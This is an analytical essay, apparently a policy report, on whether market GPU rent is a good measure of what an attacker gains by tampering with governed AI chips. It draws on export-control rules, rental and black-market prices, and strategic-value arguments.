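An inspector who finds one freed chip will probably check the rest, so a holder with 10,000 chips faces a small chance of losing all of them at once. Investors may want more compensation for that risk than the average loss.

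The chance of loss also varies with the attacker. The main threat considered in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion. Such a project risks detection and cannot advertise for customers, so it gains only from the chip hours it can use itself. The paper's more demanding case is a state that unlocks chips openly. A state can keep foreign inspectors away from chips on its own territory, so *h* is close to zero unless someone can disable the chips remotely.

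### Spot prices as a guide to insecure use

Most of the discount on spot rentals has little to do with the risk that the provider will take the chip back, so it is a poor measure of how much this kind of risk lowers a chip's value. The listed rates that Lai and colleagues used put spot H100s 71.5% below uninterrupted ones. Taking the same percentage off the $2.35 contract rate would value the freed chip at less than $500, which would overstate the effect of the risk.

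DoiT, a company that tracks cloud prices, gives both of Amazon's H100 machines in northern Virginia a disruption rating of under 5%. According to DoiT's *AWS EC2 p5.48xlarge*, the spot price for the eight-GPU machine is 66% to 71% below the on-demand price in four of the region's zones, with no discount in the other two. DoiT's *AWS EC2 p5.4xlarge* lists discounts on the single-GPU machine of 17%, 30% and 81% in three zones and none in a fourth. This spread more likely reflects differences in spare capacity between zones than differences in risk. Even if the rating meant a 5% chance of interruption every month, a customer who lost two hours' work per interruption would lose an average of six minutes a month.

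The size of the discount also depends on which price an analyst compares with the spot rate. Holori's *Azure standard nd96isrh100 v5 Price* lists Azure's server of eight H100s at $18.17 an hour on the spot market in April 2026, which is 82% below the on-demand price but only 58% below the rate for a three-year reservation. That spot rate is $2.27 per GPU, about what other companies' customers paid for a guaranteed year. SemiAnalysis's survey that month put the middle half of one-year contracts at $2.10 to $2.70. Azure's 82% discount therefore mostly reflects a high list price, and applying it to a contract rate would greatly understate what a freed chip is worth.

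Spot chips are also scattered across many servers with slow links between them, as Lai and colleagues note. In a simulation of a job that needed GPUs in pairs, with up to eight spot GPUs on four servers, at least one GPU was unpaired 70% of the time. A freed fleet may not have this problem, because its chips can stay together in their holder's data centre. Freed chips also keep running during a shortage, when a provider is most likely to withdraw spot capacity and an hour of computing is worth most.

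On the other hand, when a provider withdraws a chip, the spot customer stops paying and can look for another machine. Someone whose freed chip is seized after a year has already paid for the attack and loses the second and third years' net rent, worth $11,600 when the attack began. A reseller that cannot promise uninterrupted service may have to accept an hourly price near the spot rate, but spot prices don't include the risk of seizure, so the calculation needs a separate term for it.

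### Why large operators need a smaller discount

A large operator that already runs its own hardware needs little of what a cloud company adds to the chip, because it has its own engineers, spare parts and network. If some of its freed chips fail, it can use others instead. Even when the biggest AI laboratories rent, they do without many of these services, because they often take bare machines on negotiated contracts. A long-contract rate therefore already excludes most of the support that raises hyperscalers' on-demand prices.

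Missing updates and legal uncertainty would still make a freed chip worth less to a large operator than a rented one. If the difference were 5% for each hour of use, the value of freeing a chip at a rental price of $2.35 an hour would fall only from $23,400 to $21,800. A mechanism meant to stop large operators should therefore not rely on freed chips being of poor quality. A large private company may have more to fear from inspectors than a small one, because a large data centre is hard to hide and detection would endanger the rest of its business. A state that acts openly has neither problem, and if its chips will not run at all under the rule, freeing them adds value equal to almost the whole net rent.

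## Attackers who cannot rent at the market price

The market rent limits what an attacker gains only if the attacker, or whoever ends up using the freed chip, could have rented instead. The argument for rent as a measure has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody will pay more to free a chip than an equal amount of computing costs elsewhere.
2. Equal computing is for rent at the market price.
3. So the market rent caps the gain from each hour on a freed chip.

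Suppose a software company has 1,000 H100s that will not run without a licence, and it has failed to get one. Its product brings in $6 for every GPU-hour it uses, and H100s rent for $2.35 an hour. The company could earn the $6 by unlocking its own chips or by renting others. Unlocking them saves only the rent, so the attack is worth at most $2.35 per GPU-hour before running costs. This limit would be the same if the product brought in $60 per GPU-hour. When an attacker can rent at the market price, a designer can therefore put a limit on the payoff without knowing anything about the attacker's business.

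Let *w* be the value of an hour of computing to the user, and *a* the cost of the cheapest equivalent hour from any other source. The gain from an hour on the freed chip, before running costs, is the smaller of *w* and *a*. For a user who can rent on the open market, *a* is at most the market rent. For anyone else, *a* is the cost of the cheapest source still available, which public prices do not show. If there is no other source, the gain is *w*.

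If the attacker resells the computing, the price it can charge depends on its customers' other options rather than its own. A company under sanctions earns no more than $2.35 an hour from customers who can rent elsewhere at that rate. A company with open access to the rental market can charge more if its customers cannot rent from anyone else.

### When equal hours are not for rent

Some users, such as a developer that wants to hide a training run from a regulator, could pay the market rate but would not get the secrecy they need. A provider can end the service or inform the authorities if it objects to what it finds in its usage records.

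That developer's next-best source may be an older chip without a governing mechanism. At the spring 2026 resale price of about $27,500, the $1 billion budget in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would buy about 36,000 H100s, excluding the cost of housing them. If the developer can buy them unnoticed, it has no reason to spend more than $27,500 on freeing an equivalent governed chip. That limit is not far above the $23,400 that the rent formula gives at $2.35 an hour, so a need for secrecy does not by itself make a freed chip enormously valuable. The limit would rise as old chips wore out and governed ones replaced them.

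A shortage can also prevent anyone from renting at the market price, as it did when on-demand H100s sold out in early 2026. A company that needed chips that April could wait or try to outbid an existing customer, and either could cost it far more than the posted rate.

Such shortages are temporary, so they add less to a chip's value than one would estimate from the highest bids. Suppose the cheapest hour a company can get costs three times the $2.35 contract rate for six months, and the market then returns to the path assumed in the worked example. At 80% use, the freed chip saves an extra $4.70 in each of 3,504 hours. These savings are worth about $15,000 when discounted like the rest of the first year's income, which raises the chip's value from $23,400 to $38,400. The company gets the full $15,000 only if it can free the chip as soon as the shortage starts. If it began developing an attack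 then and needed a year, the attack would be ready six months after the shortage ended.

Export controls can shut out a buyer for much longer, possibly for the whole life of the chip.

### Who may rent under US rules

Until November 2026, US law left the cap largely in place for Chinese companies. Neither they nor their overseas subsidiaries could freely buy the most advanced accelerators (Liu 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*), but they could rent them. The Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), advised in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). Chinese companies came to dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia (Garcia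 Herrero 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). A Chinese developer could rent a chip in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy, so it had little reason to pay more than the Malaysian rent to unlock a smuggled one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know the data centre will give significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide applications case by case. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an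 online shop displays.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of the 100,000-chip cluster a leading developer might use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the count covers "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading one cluster over several buildings. The rule also applies when a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after receiving its chips.

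A Chinese start-up that needs 64 H100s can still rent them legally from a data centre below the threshold, so the cap holds for it. For a developer that needs thousands of connected chips, the cap depends on whether its provider gets a licence.

In practice, suppliers restrict rentals to Chinese firms more than the law requires. Even before the rule, Nvidia had told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their business must come from customers outside China (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). After the rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia's chips reportedly told neoclouds that they would supply none if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, citing a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources). If most sellers take the same position, even the start-up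 with its lawful 64-chip order may find no one to rent to it.

Data centres inside the United States are another possible source. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article of 4 December, that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act could close this route. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips by persons from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but would not itself ban anything. The law firm Freshfields notes that Congress could pass it separately or as part of the annual defence bill, and that its effect would depend on the regulations BIS wrote.

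The scope of the bill is still in dispute. The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that industry groups and foreign governments worry instead that the bill would give the United States sweeping powers over a service that crosses many borders.

Barring one group of customers can lower the rent for everybody else. The B300 rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November, according to an index from the start-up Liquid Compute cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, said that Asian data centres were offering US buyers the capacity they had meant for Chinese tenants. An analyst who used the public rate would conclude that freeing a B300 had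 become 7% less valuable per hour, just as Chinese developers were losing their main alternative to tampering.

The rule probably did not cause all of the fall. Jain said the price had already begun to drop in October, and his company, which is building an exchange for computing capacity, benefits from attention to its index. But one would expect the price to fall when some buyers have to leave a market and the chips stay.

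### Rents inside China

The best-known evidence on Chinese rents suggests that barred buyers do not value a working chip more than the market does. In September 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that four small Chinese cloud providers were charging about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, according to TrendForce's *China Bypasses Restrictions to Acquire NVIDIA Chips* (2024). A similar server cost about $10 an hour in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. The price per GPU-hour was therefore about $0.75 in China and $1.25 in the United States, or 40% lower in China despite the export controls.

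The newspaper, quoted in *Nvidia's AI Chips Are Cheaper In China Than the US* (Low, 2024), took the low rents as a sign that chips were plentiful in China and that buyers were getting round the controls. A ban on sales makes computing more expensive only if it reduces the supply relative to demand. If smugglers bring in enough chips, or the country already has enough, a company that cannot legally buy a chip can still rent one cheaply from a local owner.

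In 2024, then, the US rent would have overstated the payoff for an attacker in China. At 80% use and $0.40 an hour in running costs, as assumed earlier, an A100 earned a net $0.60 an hour at the US rate but only $0.20 at the Chinese rate. A mechanism strong enough to deter American companies from tampering with A100s for profit would have been more than strong enough to deter Chinese companies.

This comparison deserves limited weight because it covers only four small sellers and an old chip. The A100 came out two years before the US restrictions, so some of those in China may have arrived legally. Small providers with hardware of doubtful origin may also have to offer a discount, as a reseller of freed chips would. The previous section suggested such a reseller might get about 70% of the market rent, and these providers were getting 60%. Still, their customers paid less than Americans did,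 which is enough to show that exclusion doesn't always raise the value of computing.

Much less is known about Chinese rents since then. Shanghai Metals Market, a company that reports commodity prices, began a daily index of them only on 21 September 2026, too late to show how they responded to the events of the previous two years. Its *Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"* (2026) explains that the index converts the rents of different chips into the price of an hour on an H100. The five products it names include the A100, Huawei's Ascend 910B and a gaming card, but no Blackwell chip. The index price includes value-added tax and electricity, so it is not directly comparable with an American rate. The company's chief analyst for computing, Liu Xiaolei, described actual transaction prices in China as opaque, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches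 Computing Power Rental Price Index*.

An average would also hide a lot of variation. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* reports that Zheng Zheng, an executive at a local network company, told the same Shanghai conference in November 2026 that China has surpluses and shortages of computing at the same time. Supply and demand are mismatched across chip models, regions and times of day or year. Old chips may stand idle in one province while a developer elsewhere cannot find a single B300. A payoff estimate therefore has to use the rent for the model of chip the attacker would free.

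### What smuggled chips cost

Where rents are missing, purchase prices are the next-best evidence. In 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the black-market price in China of Nvidia's DGX B300, a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, had risen from 4 million yuan to more than 8 million (about $1.1 million) in six months. The server typically sells for about $400,000 in the United States, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market*. The figures come from interviews with Chinese chip traders, who may benefit if the chips seem scarce.

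At the same exchange rate, the earlier price of 4 million yuan is about $550,000, or 38% more than the US price. Smuggling was already illegal then. The premium rose to 175% when, according to Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China*, a crackdown on smuggling cut supply as demand was surging. The price a barred buyer pays seems to depend much more on how well governments enforce the ban than on whether a ban exists, which fits the low rents of 2024.

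US enforcement was only one cause. Tom's Hardware's *Five year old Nvidia A100 servers triple in price in China* reports that Chinese customs had also stopped chips that the United States had approved for sale. Buyers turned to the chips they could still get, and the price of an A100 server rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000. Some large Chinese companies were also trying to get Huawei's chips, according to Semafor. If a company can do its work on Huawei's chips, their price limits what it would pay to remove the controls on an Nvidia chip.

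In some ways, a smuggled chip is a better comparison than a rented one for a chip freed by tampering, because the black-market price already reflects the lack of support and some risk of losing the chip. Nvidia told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that it gives no service or support to unauthorised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in USD1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*.

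The user-cost formula from the discussion of chip values converts these prices into the rents that would justify them. The table assumes a 10% discount rate, 80% use and running costs of $0.40 an hour. (A B300 uses more power than the H100 for which that figure was calculated, so the rents are slightly too low.)

| Price per GPU, with its share of the server | Loss of value in a year | Rent needed per GPU-hour |
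|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (United States) | 25% | $3.00 |
| $50,000 (United States) | 50% | $4.78 |
| $137,500 (black market in China) | 25% | $7.37 |
| $137,500 (black market in China) | 50% | $12.27 |

On Liquid Compute's index, the B300 rented for $4.55 an hour in November 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026. By then, renters outside China were paying more than a smuggled server needs to earn if it loses a quarter of its value in a year, so $400,000 was a bargain for anyone who could get a server at that price and rent it out. The gap between $400,000 and $1.1 million therefore exaggerates how much more an hour of computing is worth in China. But if black-market buyers expect prices to fall by half within a year, they must value an hour at about $12, well above any of the rates outside China.

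If a barred company could replace its governed server only on the black market, its payoff from tampering would be at most $137,500 per chip. At that maximum, it would need 411 chips to come out ahead on the hypothetical $50 million attack described earlier. A company that could buy an unrestricted server at the US price would need 1,163. Both numbers assume that the rule makes the governed chips useless to their holder.

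Governed chips would also change the prices used to estimate what tampering with them is worth. The smuggled chips now on sale in China work without any tampering. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. At SemiAnalysis's earlier ratio of about 48,000 GPUs to 100 megawatts, that would be about 720,000 chips of the GB300 generation, and more if many of them are older models that draw less power. The estimate rests partly on trade statistics that mix AI servers with ordinary ones, and SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data. If future chips refused to run in China, this supply would stop growing and working chips would become more expensive, so today's black-market price may understate what the first chips unlocked by tampering would sell for. A cheap attack that worked on every chip would bring the price down again.

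The black-market price of a B300 rack had reached $2.8 million by November 2026, according to Downing. A rack can hold several eight-GPU servers, so the price per chip had not necessarily risen again.

### Renting to China instead of selling

The US government can choose whether the cap applies to Chinese companies by deciding whether they may rent. In CNAS's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that it should let them. They were responding to a deal under which the government would take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from selling the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. They argued that a seller loses control of a chip for good, while a cloud company keeps the hardware and can check who its customers are, watch for links to the Chinese military and cut off a customer at any time. Each rental renewal is also a chance to negotiate, they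 wrote, whereas buyers replace their chips only every three or four years. American firms would earn money both from selling the chips to cloud companies and from renting them out.

Open rentals would also reduce the incentive to tamper. A Chinese company that could rent B300s for $7.19 an hour would have no commercial reason to pay more than that for an hour on a smuggled chip, whether or not that chip had a mechanism to defeat. The payoff from tampering would fall back to the market rental price, which designers can observe.

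The main objection is that a rented chip is just as useful for a dangerous purpose as an owned one. BIS justifies its rule by arguing that access to enough computing power can help train models for weapons development or cyber-espionage, wherever the data centre is. Egan and Heim answer that the provider can check its customers, but this works only if the provider can find out who ultimately controls them. The rule asks data centres to investigate indirect as well as direct ownership, which suggests that BIS does not think a customer's name and address are enough.

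Others would allow rentals but restrict the chips on offer. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) urged the Commerce Department to hold remote access at US cloud companies to the same technical threshold as chip sales. Chinese customers could then rent only the chips they could also buy, which would exclude the best ones. The rental market would therefore not cap the value of removing the controls from one of those chips.

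It is also unclear how much influence the United States gains by supplying China at all. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that the decision to sell H200s to China does not seem to have weakened the country's effort to develop its own chips. Renting might do even less, because a company that could lose access at any renewal has a strong reason to look for another source.

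Uncertainty about future access also weakens the cap that market rent places on the value of an attack, because an attacker has to consider what computing will cost over the freed chips' whole life. Suppose a Chinese developer can rent at the market rate today but sees a 50% chance that the US government will cut it off, which would double its cost for the same computing. Its expected cost for later hours is then 1.5 times the market rent, so it may spend more on an attack than today's rent would justify, even before it loses access.

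## Price, value to the user and harm to others

An hour on an H100 has a market price and a value to whoever uses it, and the work may also harm other people. Rental data give only the price. In a competitive market, the price is close to what an hour is worth to the marginal buyer, the customer who would stop renting if the price rose slightly. Many other customers would keep renting at much higher prices. The people the work might harm have no part in setting the price.

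### What an hour is worth to its user

In *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, Marshall defined consumer's surplus as the most a buyer would pay for something rather than go without it, minus what the buyer pays. In his example, a man buys seven pounds of tea a year at 2 shillings a pound. He would have paid 20 shillings for the first pound, 14 for the second and so on, down to 2 for the seventh. The tea is worth 59 shillings to him and costs 14, so his surplus is 45 shillings.

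GPU-hours work in the same way. Suppose a company has five possible jobs that each need 1,000 GPU-hours, and the jobs are worth $20, $10, $6, $3 and $2 per GPU-hour. At a rent of $2.35 it does the first four, which are worth $39,000 and cost $9,400, leaving a surplus of $29,600. If the rent falls to $1.70, the company does the fifth job as well. The value of its computing rises to $41,000, while its bill falls to $8,500. An analyst who measured value by the bill would wrongly conclude that the company was getting less from its computing.

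If this company could not rent, the value of freeing its own chips would depend on how many hours it freed. The first 1,000 hours would be worth $20 each and the fourth 1,000 only $3 each, so the payoff per chip would shrink as the fleet grew. In a large training run, by contrast, a chip adds almost nothing until the holder has enough to finish, because half a run may be worth very little.

SemiAnalysis argued in April 2026 that customers of AI tools get back five to ten times what they spend, so GPU rents could rise a long way before demand fell. As an example, it said it had used billions of tokens in one week at about $5 per million, and it considered the time saved to be worth far more than that. If the same multiples applied to GPU-hours, an hour that rents for $2.35 would be worth $11.75 to $23.50 to its user. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, a freed H100 would be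 worth $152,000 to $313,000 to a user with no other source of computing, compared with $23,400 at the market rent. Even the low end of that range is above the $137,500 per chip that a smuggled B300 cost in China, so anyone who could buy on that black market would not pay so much to free an H100.

SemiAnalysis's argument relies on the average return, but the rent depends on the least valuable work that still gets a chip. In the five-job example, the average hour is worth $9.75 at a rent of $2.35, more than four times the cost. Yet the company would drop its fourth job if the rent rose above $3. If many customers have jobs like that one, rents can stop rising while the average return is still high.

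The attacker may also earn little money when the value to the final user is high. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users of AI chatbots whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a random sum between $1 and $500. From the answers they estimated that users would want $124.50 on average, with a median of about $11. Multiplied by the number of users, the average gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, about 12 times an estimate of the four main providers' worldwide consumer revenue in 2025. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, reports that a July survey raised the total to $183 billion because the number of users had grown. The total is uncertain because the offers were hypothetical and 12% of respondents to the March survey turned down even $500.

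A company that tampered with governed chips to run a chatbot would collect the revenue, while its customers would keep the surplus, meaning any value they got beyond what they paid. An hour of chip time is therefore worth to a commercial attacker only what the attacker can charge for it or save by using it. A government might count its citizens' surplus as part of its own gain.

### A banned training run

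Suppose a regulator bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A developer holds 100,000 governed H100s that block such runs but do all other work normally. At peak speed an H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second, and the developer expects to achieve 40% of that. The run would need

10^26 / (0.4 × 990 × 10^12 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million GPU-hours,

or 29 days on all 100,000 chips. Those hours would rent for about $165 million at the March 2026 rate of $2.35, and for $119 million at the October 2025 rate of $1.70.

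A regulator can use the $165 million to judge who could afford the run, but it does not measure what the developer would gain by tampering. The chips could do permitted work during the same 29 days, and the developer could rent them out for about $165 million. That income is a cost of the banned run. If the finished model is worth *W* to the developer and defeating the mechanism costs *B*, tampering pays when

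*W* > $165 million + *B*.

Running costs are the same either way, so they cancel out. If the earlier invented attack, which costs $50 million plus $2,000 per chip, always works, *B* is $250 million and the developer tampers when the model is worth more than $415 million. At a rent of $1.70, that threshold would be only $369 million. The higher rent discourages tampering here because it makes the permitted work more attractive. If the governed chips would not run at all without tampering, a higher rent would encourage it.

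The run became $46 million more expensive between October and March because customers wanted more chips for AI agents and memory was scarce. Neither affected how dangerous the model would be, because the same operations on the same data would have produced the same model, which could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid.

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* proposes treating AI's effect on international security as one. CNAS (2026) recommends that governments shape market incentives so that companies bear more of the costs of AI safety and security. If developers had to pay for the damage their models caused, some of the harm would enter *W* as an expected loss. Without such a rule, a developer would still pay $2.35 per GPU-hour to train a model that caused $1 billion of damage,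 or about $14 for every GPU-hour of its training.

Whether a mechanism deters an attacker depends on what the attacker would gain, but how much society should spend on it depends on the harm it would prevent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a mechanism will fail to prevent a run that would do $10 billion of damage. Extra protection that cuts the chance to 2% is worth up to $800 million, even if the attacker would gain far less than that from the run. A designer who considered only the attacker's gain might decide that the original protection was good enough.

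### Laws that counted the cost of computing

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a bill that never took effect, used cloud prices to help decide which models to regulate. It would have covered a newly trained model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing. The developer would have assessed that price at the start of training.

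The banned run in the example above would fall outside the bill at any rent below $1.43. A more efficient developer that reached 50% of peak speed would need 56 million GPU-hours. At SemiAnalysis's one-year contract rates, those hours would have cost $95 million in October 2025 and $132 million in March 2026, so the bill would have covered the model only if training had started in March. At the firm's composite rate of $2.84, the October run would have cost $159 million, so the developer's choice between two reasonable price series would have determined whether the bill covered its model.

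The price test was meant to exempt smaller developers who, as computing became cheaper, could afford 10^26 operations but might struggle with the cost of compliance. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that adding the test severely weakened the bill, since an earlier draft had covered any model above 10^26 operations, as well as models of similar ability. The bill's definition of critical harm required mass casualties or, for some kinds of harm, at least $500 million of damage, and did not depend on rental prices.

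Later laws measure the size of the developer separately from the price of computing. California's SB 53 (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever they cost, and places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act set a threshold of $100 million spent on computing, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The final version replaced that threshold with California's revenue test, according to the group's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would compare a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risk.

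### Strategic value

States may want computing for reasons that have little to do with money. O'Gara and colleagues write that secretly evading a hardware mechanism could confer "significant economic or military advantages". These advantages are often relative to a rival. If two states agree to limit their training runs, breaking the agreement is worth most to the first to do so unnoticed. A state that only suspects its rival of cheating may also break the agreement for fear of falling behind. New intelligence about a rival can therefore suddenly raise the value of an hour of computing to either state, while the rental price stays the same.

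An AI system's military value may also depend little on how much computing went into it. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a system matters strategically if it lets one side destroy the other's forces at a fraction of what they cost to defend or replace, regardless of the computing used. Suppose a state spends $1 million renting about 426,000 GPU-hours to train a guidance model. If the model lets cheap drones destroy 1,000 vehicles worth $5 million each, the enemy loses $5 billion, which is 5,000 times the rent. Rules that limit only very large training runs would not prevent one this small.

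Tampering can also weaken a state's strategic position. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a possible standoff in which states threaten one another's AI projects. Those states have a reason to accept verification, because it reduces the risk of sabotage or a pre-emptive attack. A state that its rivals caught tampering would lose that protection, so it could lose more than it gained even if the freed computing were very useful.

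An analyst who cannot estimate strategic value can still calculate how high it would have to be for tampering to be worthwhile, which was $415 million in the example of the banned run. Spending on legal training runs gives some idea of whether a government might value a run that highly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and that the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A government willing to spend $1 billion on such a run for strategic reasons might well value a banned one at more than $415 million, in which case the invented mechanism would not stop it.

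### More buyers as costs fall

The most advanced models are becoming more expensive to train, but matching an older model's performance is becoming cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) reports that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3 used.

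In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) builds an economic framework around this fall in costs. Each actor compares a capability's value to it with the cost of acquiring it. Once a leading developer has demonstrated the capability, the cost of reproducing it falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then have a reason to acquire it, even if none of them values it more than before. Controls on dangerous capabilities can therefore weaken without any change in policy.

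An invented example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a dangerous capability initially costs $165 million to reproduce, and that cost falls tenfold every two years, as Mosaic claimed for GPT-3. Two actors would pay up to $1 billion for it, five up to $200 million, ten up to $60 million, thirty up to $20 million and a hundred up to $6 million. The last column assumes that controls make the capability ten times as expensive for everyone.

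| Year | Cost without controls | Actors willing to pay | Actors willing to pay with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $165 million | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | $52 million | 17 | 2 |
| 2 | $16.5 million | 47 | 7 |
| 3 | $5.2 million | 147 | 17 |

The controls delay each group by two years. In general, if controls multiply the cost by *m* and the cost falls at this speed, the delay is 2 × log₁₀ *m* years, so doubling the cost causes a delay of about seven months. The 38% rise in H100 rents from October 2025 to March 2026 would by itself have offset only about three months of the fall in cost. Rents therefore affect the number of willing actors much less than technical progress does at that speed.

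Sytsma concludes that export controls, rules on cloud access and other tools that raise the cost of a capability deter only actors for whom it is worth little more than it costs. In the example, the two actors who would pay $1 billion can afford the capability within about five months, even at ten times the price. A mechanism on a chip also raises costs, so it has the same weakness if such actors can pay to defeat it.

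The framework also compares the number of actors who want a capability with the number the authorities will tolerate having it. If the authorities will tolerate two, they have to stop five others at the start of the example and 145 after three years without controls. Whether they can keep stopping them depends on how fast the cost of enforcement grows with the number of actors. Sytsma therefore recommends methods whose costs grow slowly, and using the time gained to protect the other inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm. For a biological weapon, those might include laboratory materials, which could stay scarce after the models become cheap.

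Mechanisms built into every new chip might suit this advice, because they can restrict more chip holders without requiring more inspectors. But as reproducing a capability takes less compute, an actor needs fewer chips and may be able to use old ones that have no mechanism.

The rent formula can mislead when computing becomes cheaper. When rents fall, so does the payoff from tampering with a governed chip that will not run, and weaker protection looks sufficient. But lower rents also let more actors afford a dangerous training run on ungoverned chips, so the danger to the public may rise even as the calculated payoff falls.

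### The case for rent

Rent is still the right measure for many ordinary cases of evasion. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips and connected them to train AI models, in breach of Nvidia's terms, and suggest that this may have been cheaper than buying data-centre chips. Market prices give a rough estimate of how much such a customer saves by breaking a rule. Ansari separates commercial attackers from well-resourced non-state groups and from states, and rent works best as a measure for the commercial group.

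Other people can also check a rent against completed rentals or a competing index, but they have no such check on a claim that evading a rule is worth $3 billion to a foreign government. An official who wants an expensive mechanism could therefore choose a high strategic value, and a company that opposes it could choose a low one. SB 53 reflects a similar concern by asking California's technology department to consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under the law's definitions.

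Marshall offers some support for relying on prices. He warned that estimates of what people would pay are "highly conjectural" far from the price they are used to, but he thought this mattered little in practice because economists mostly study small changes around that price. His reasoning holds for a company that can rent, since the relevant price is the one it already sees. But if a developer has just lost access to all legal computing, the relevant figure is the most it would pay rather than go without, and market data contain almost no evidence of that.

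Market rent can be checked, but that doesn't make it the right measure of what tampering is worth. When a state is the main threat, an analyst can report both the payoff at market rent and the strategic value at which the attack would become worthwhile. Others can then check the first figure and argue about whether the second is plausible.

### When rent is a minimum

The market rent is the least that tampering with a governed chip is worth if the rule makes the chip useless to its holder and the holder can sell the freed hours at the market rate. The holder can rent the chip out, or use it for its own work if that is worth more. A mechanism that costs less to defeat than the net rent is therefore too weak against such a holder, whatever its motives. A mechanism that costs more to defeat is not necessarily adequate, because it may still be too weak against a state or a company with no other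 source of computing.

A holder that must hide its freed chips may be unable to rent them out. Suppose a secret laboratory can use its H100s only 20% of the time, for work worth the market rent of $2.35 an hour. Each chip then produces work worth an average of $0.47 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run, which leaves roughly $600 a year. The rent formula, which assumes 80% use, gives $12,965 for the first year. The formula therefore greatly overstates the laboratory's payoff unless its work is worth much more than the market rent.

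The usual figure can also be too high where local rents are lower. In 2024, for example, the American rent was too high a figure for anyone who could rent out A100s only to Chinese customers. The full rent is also not a minimum for the value of tampering if the chip can still do useful work under the rule, because the holder could earn part of that rent without tampering.
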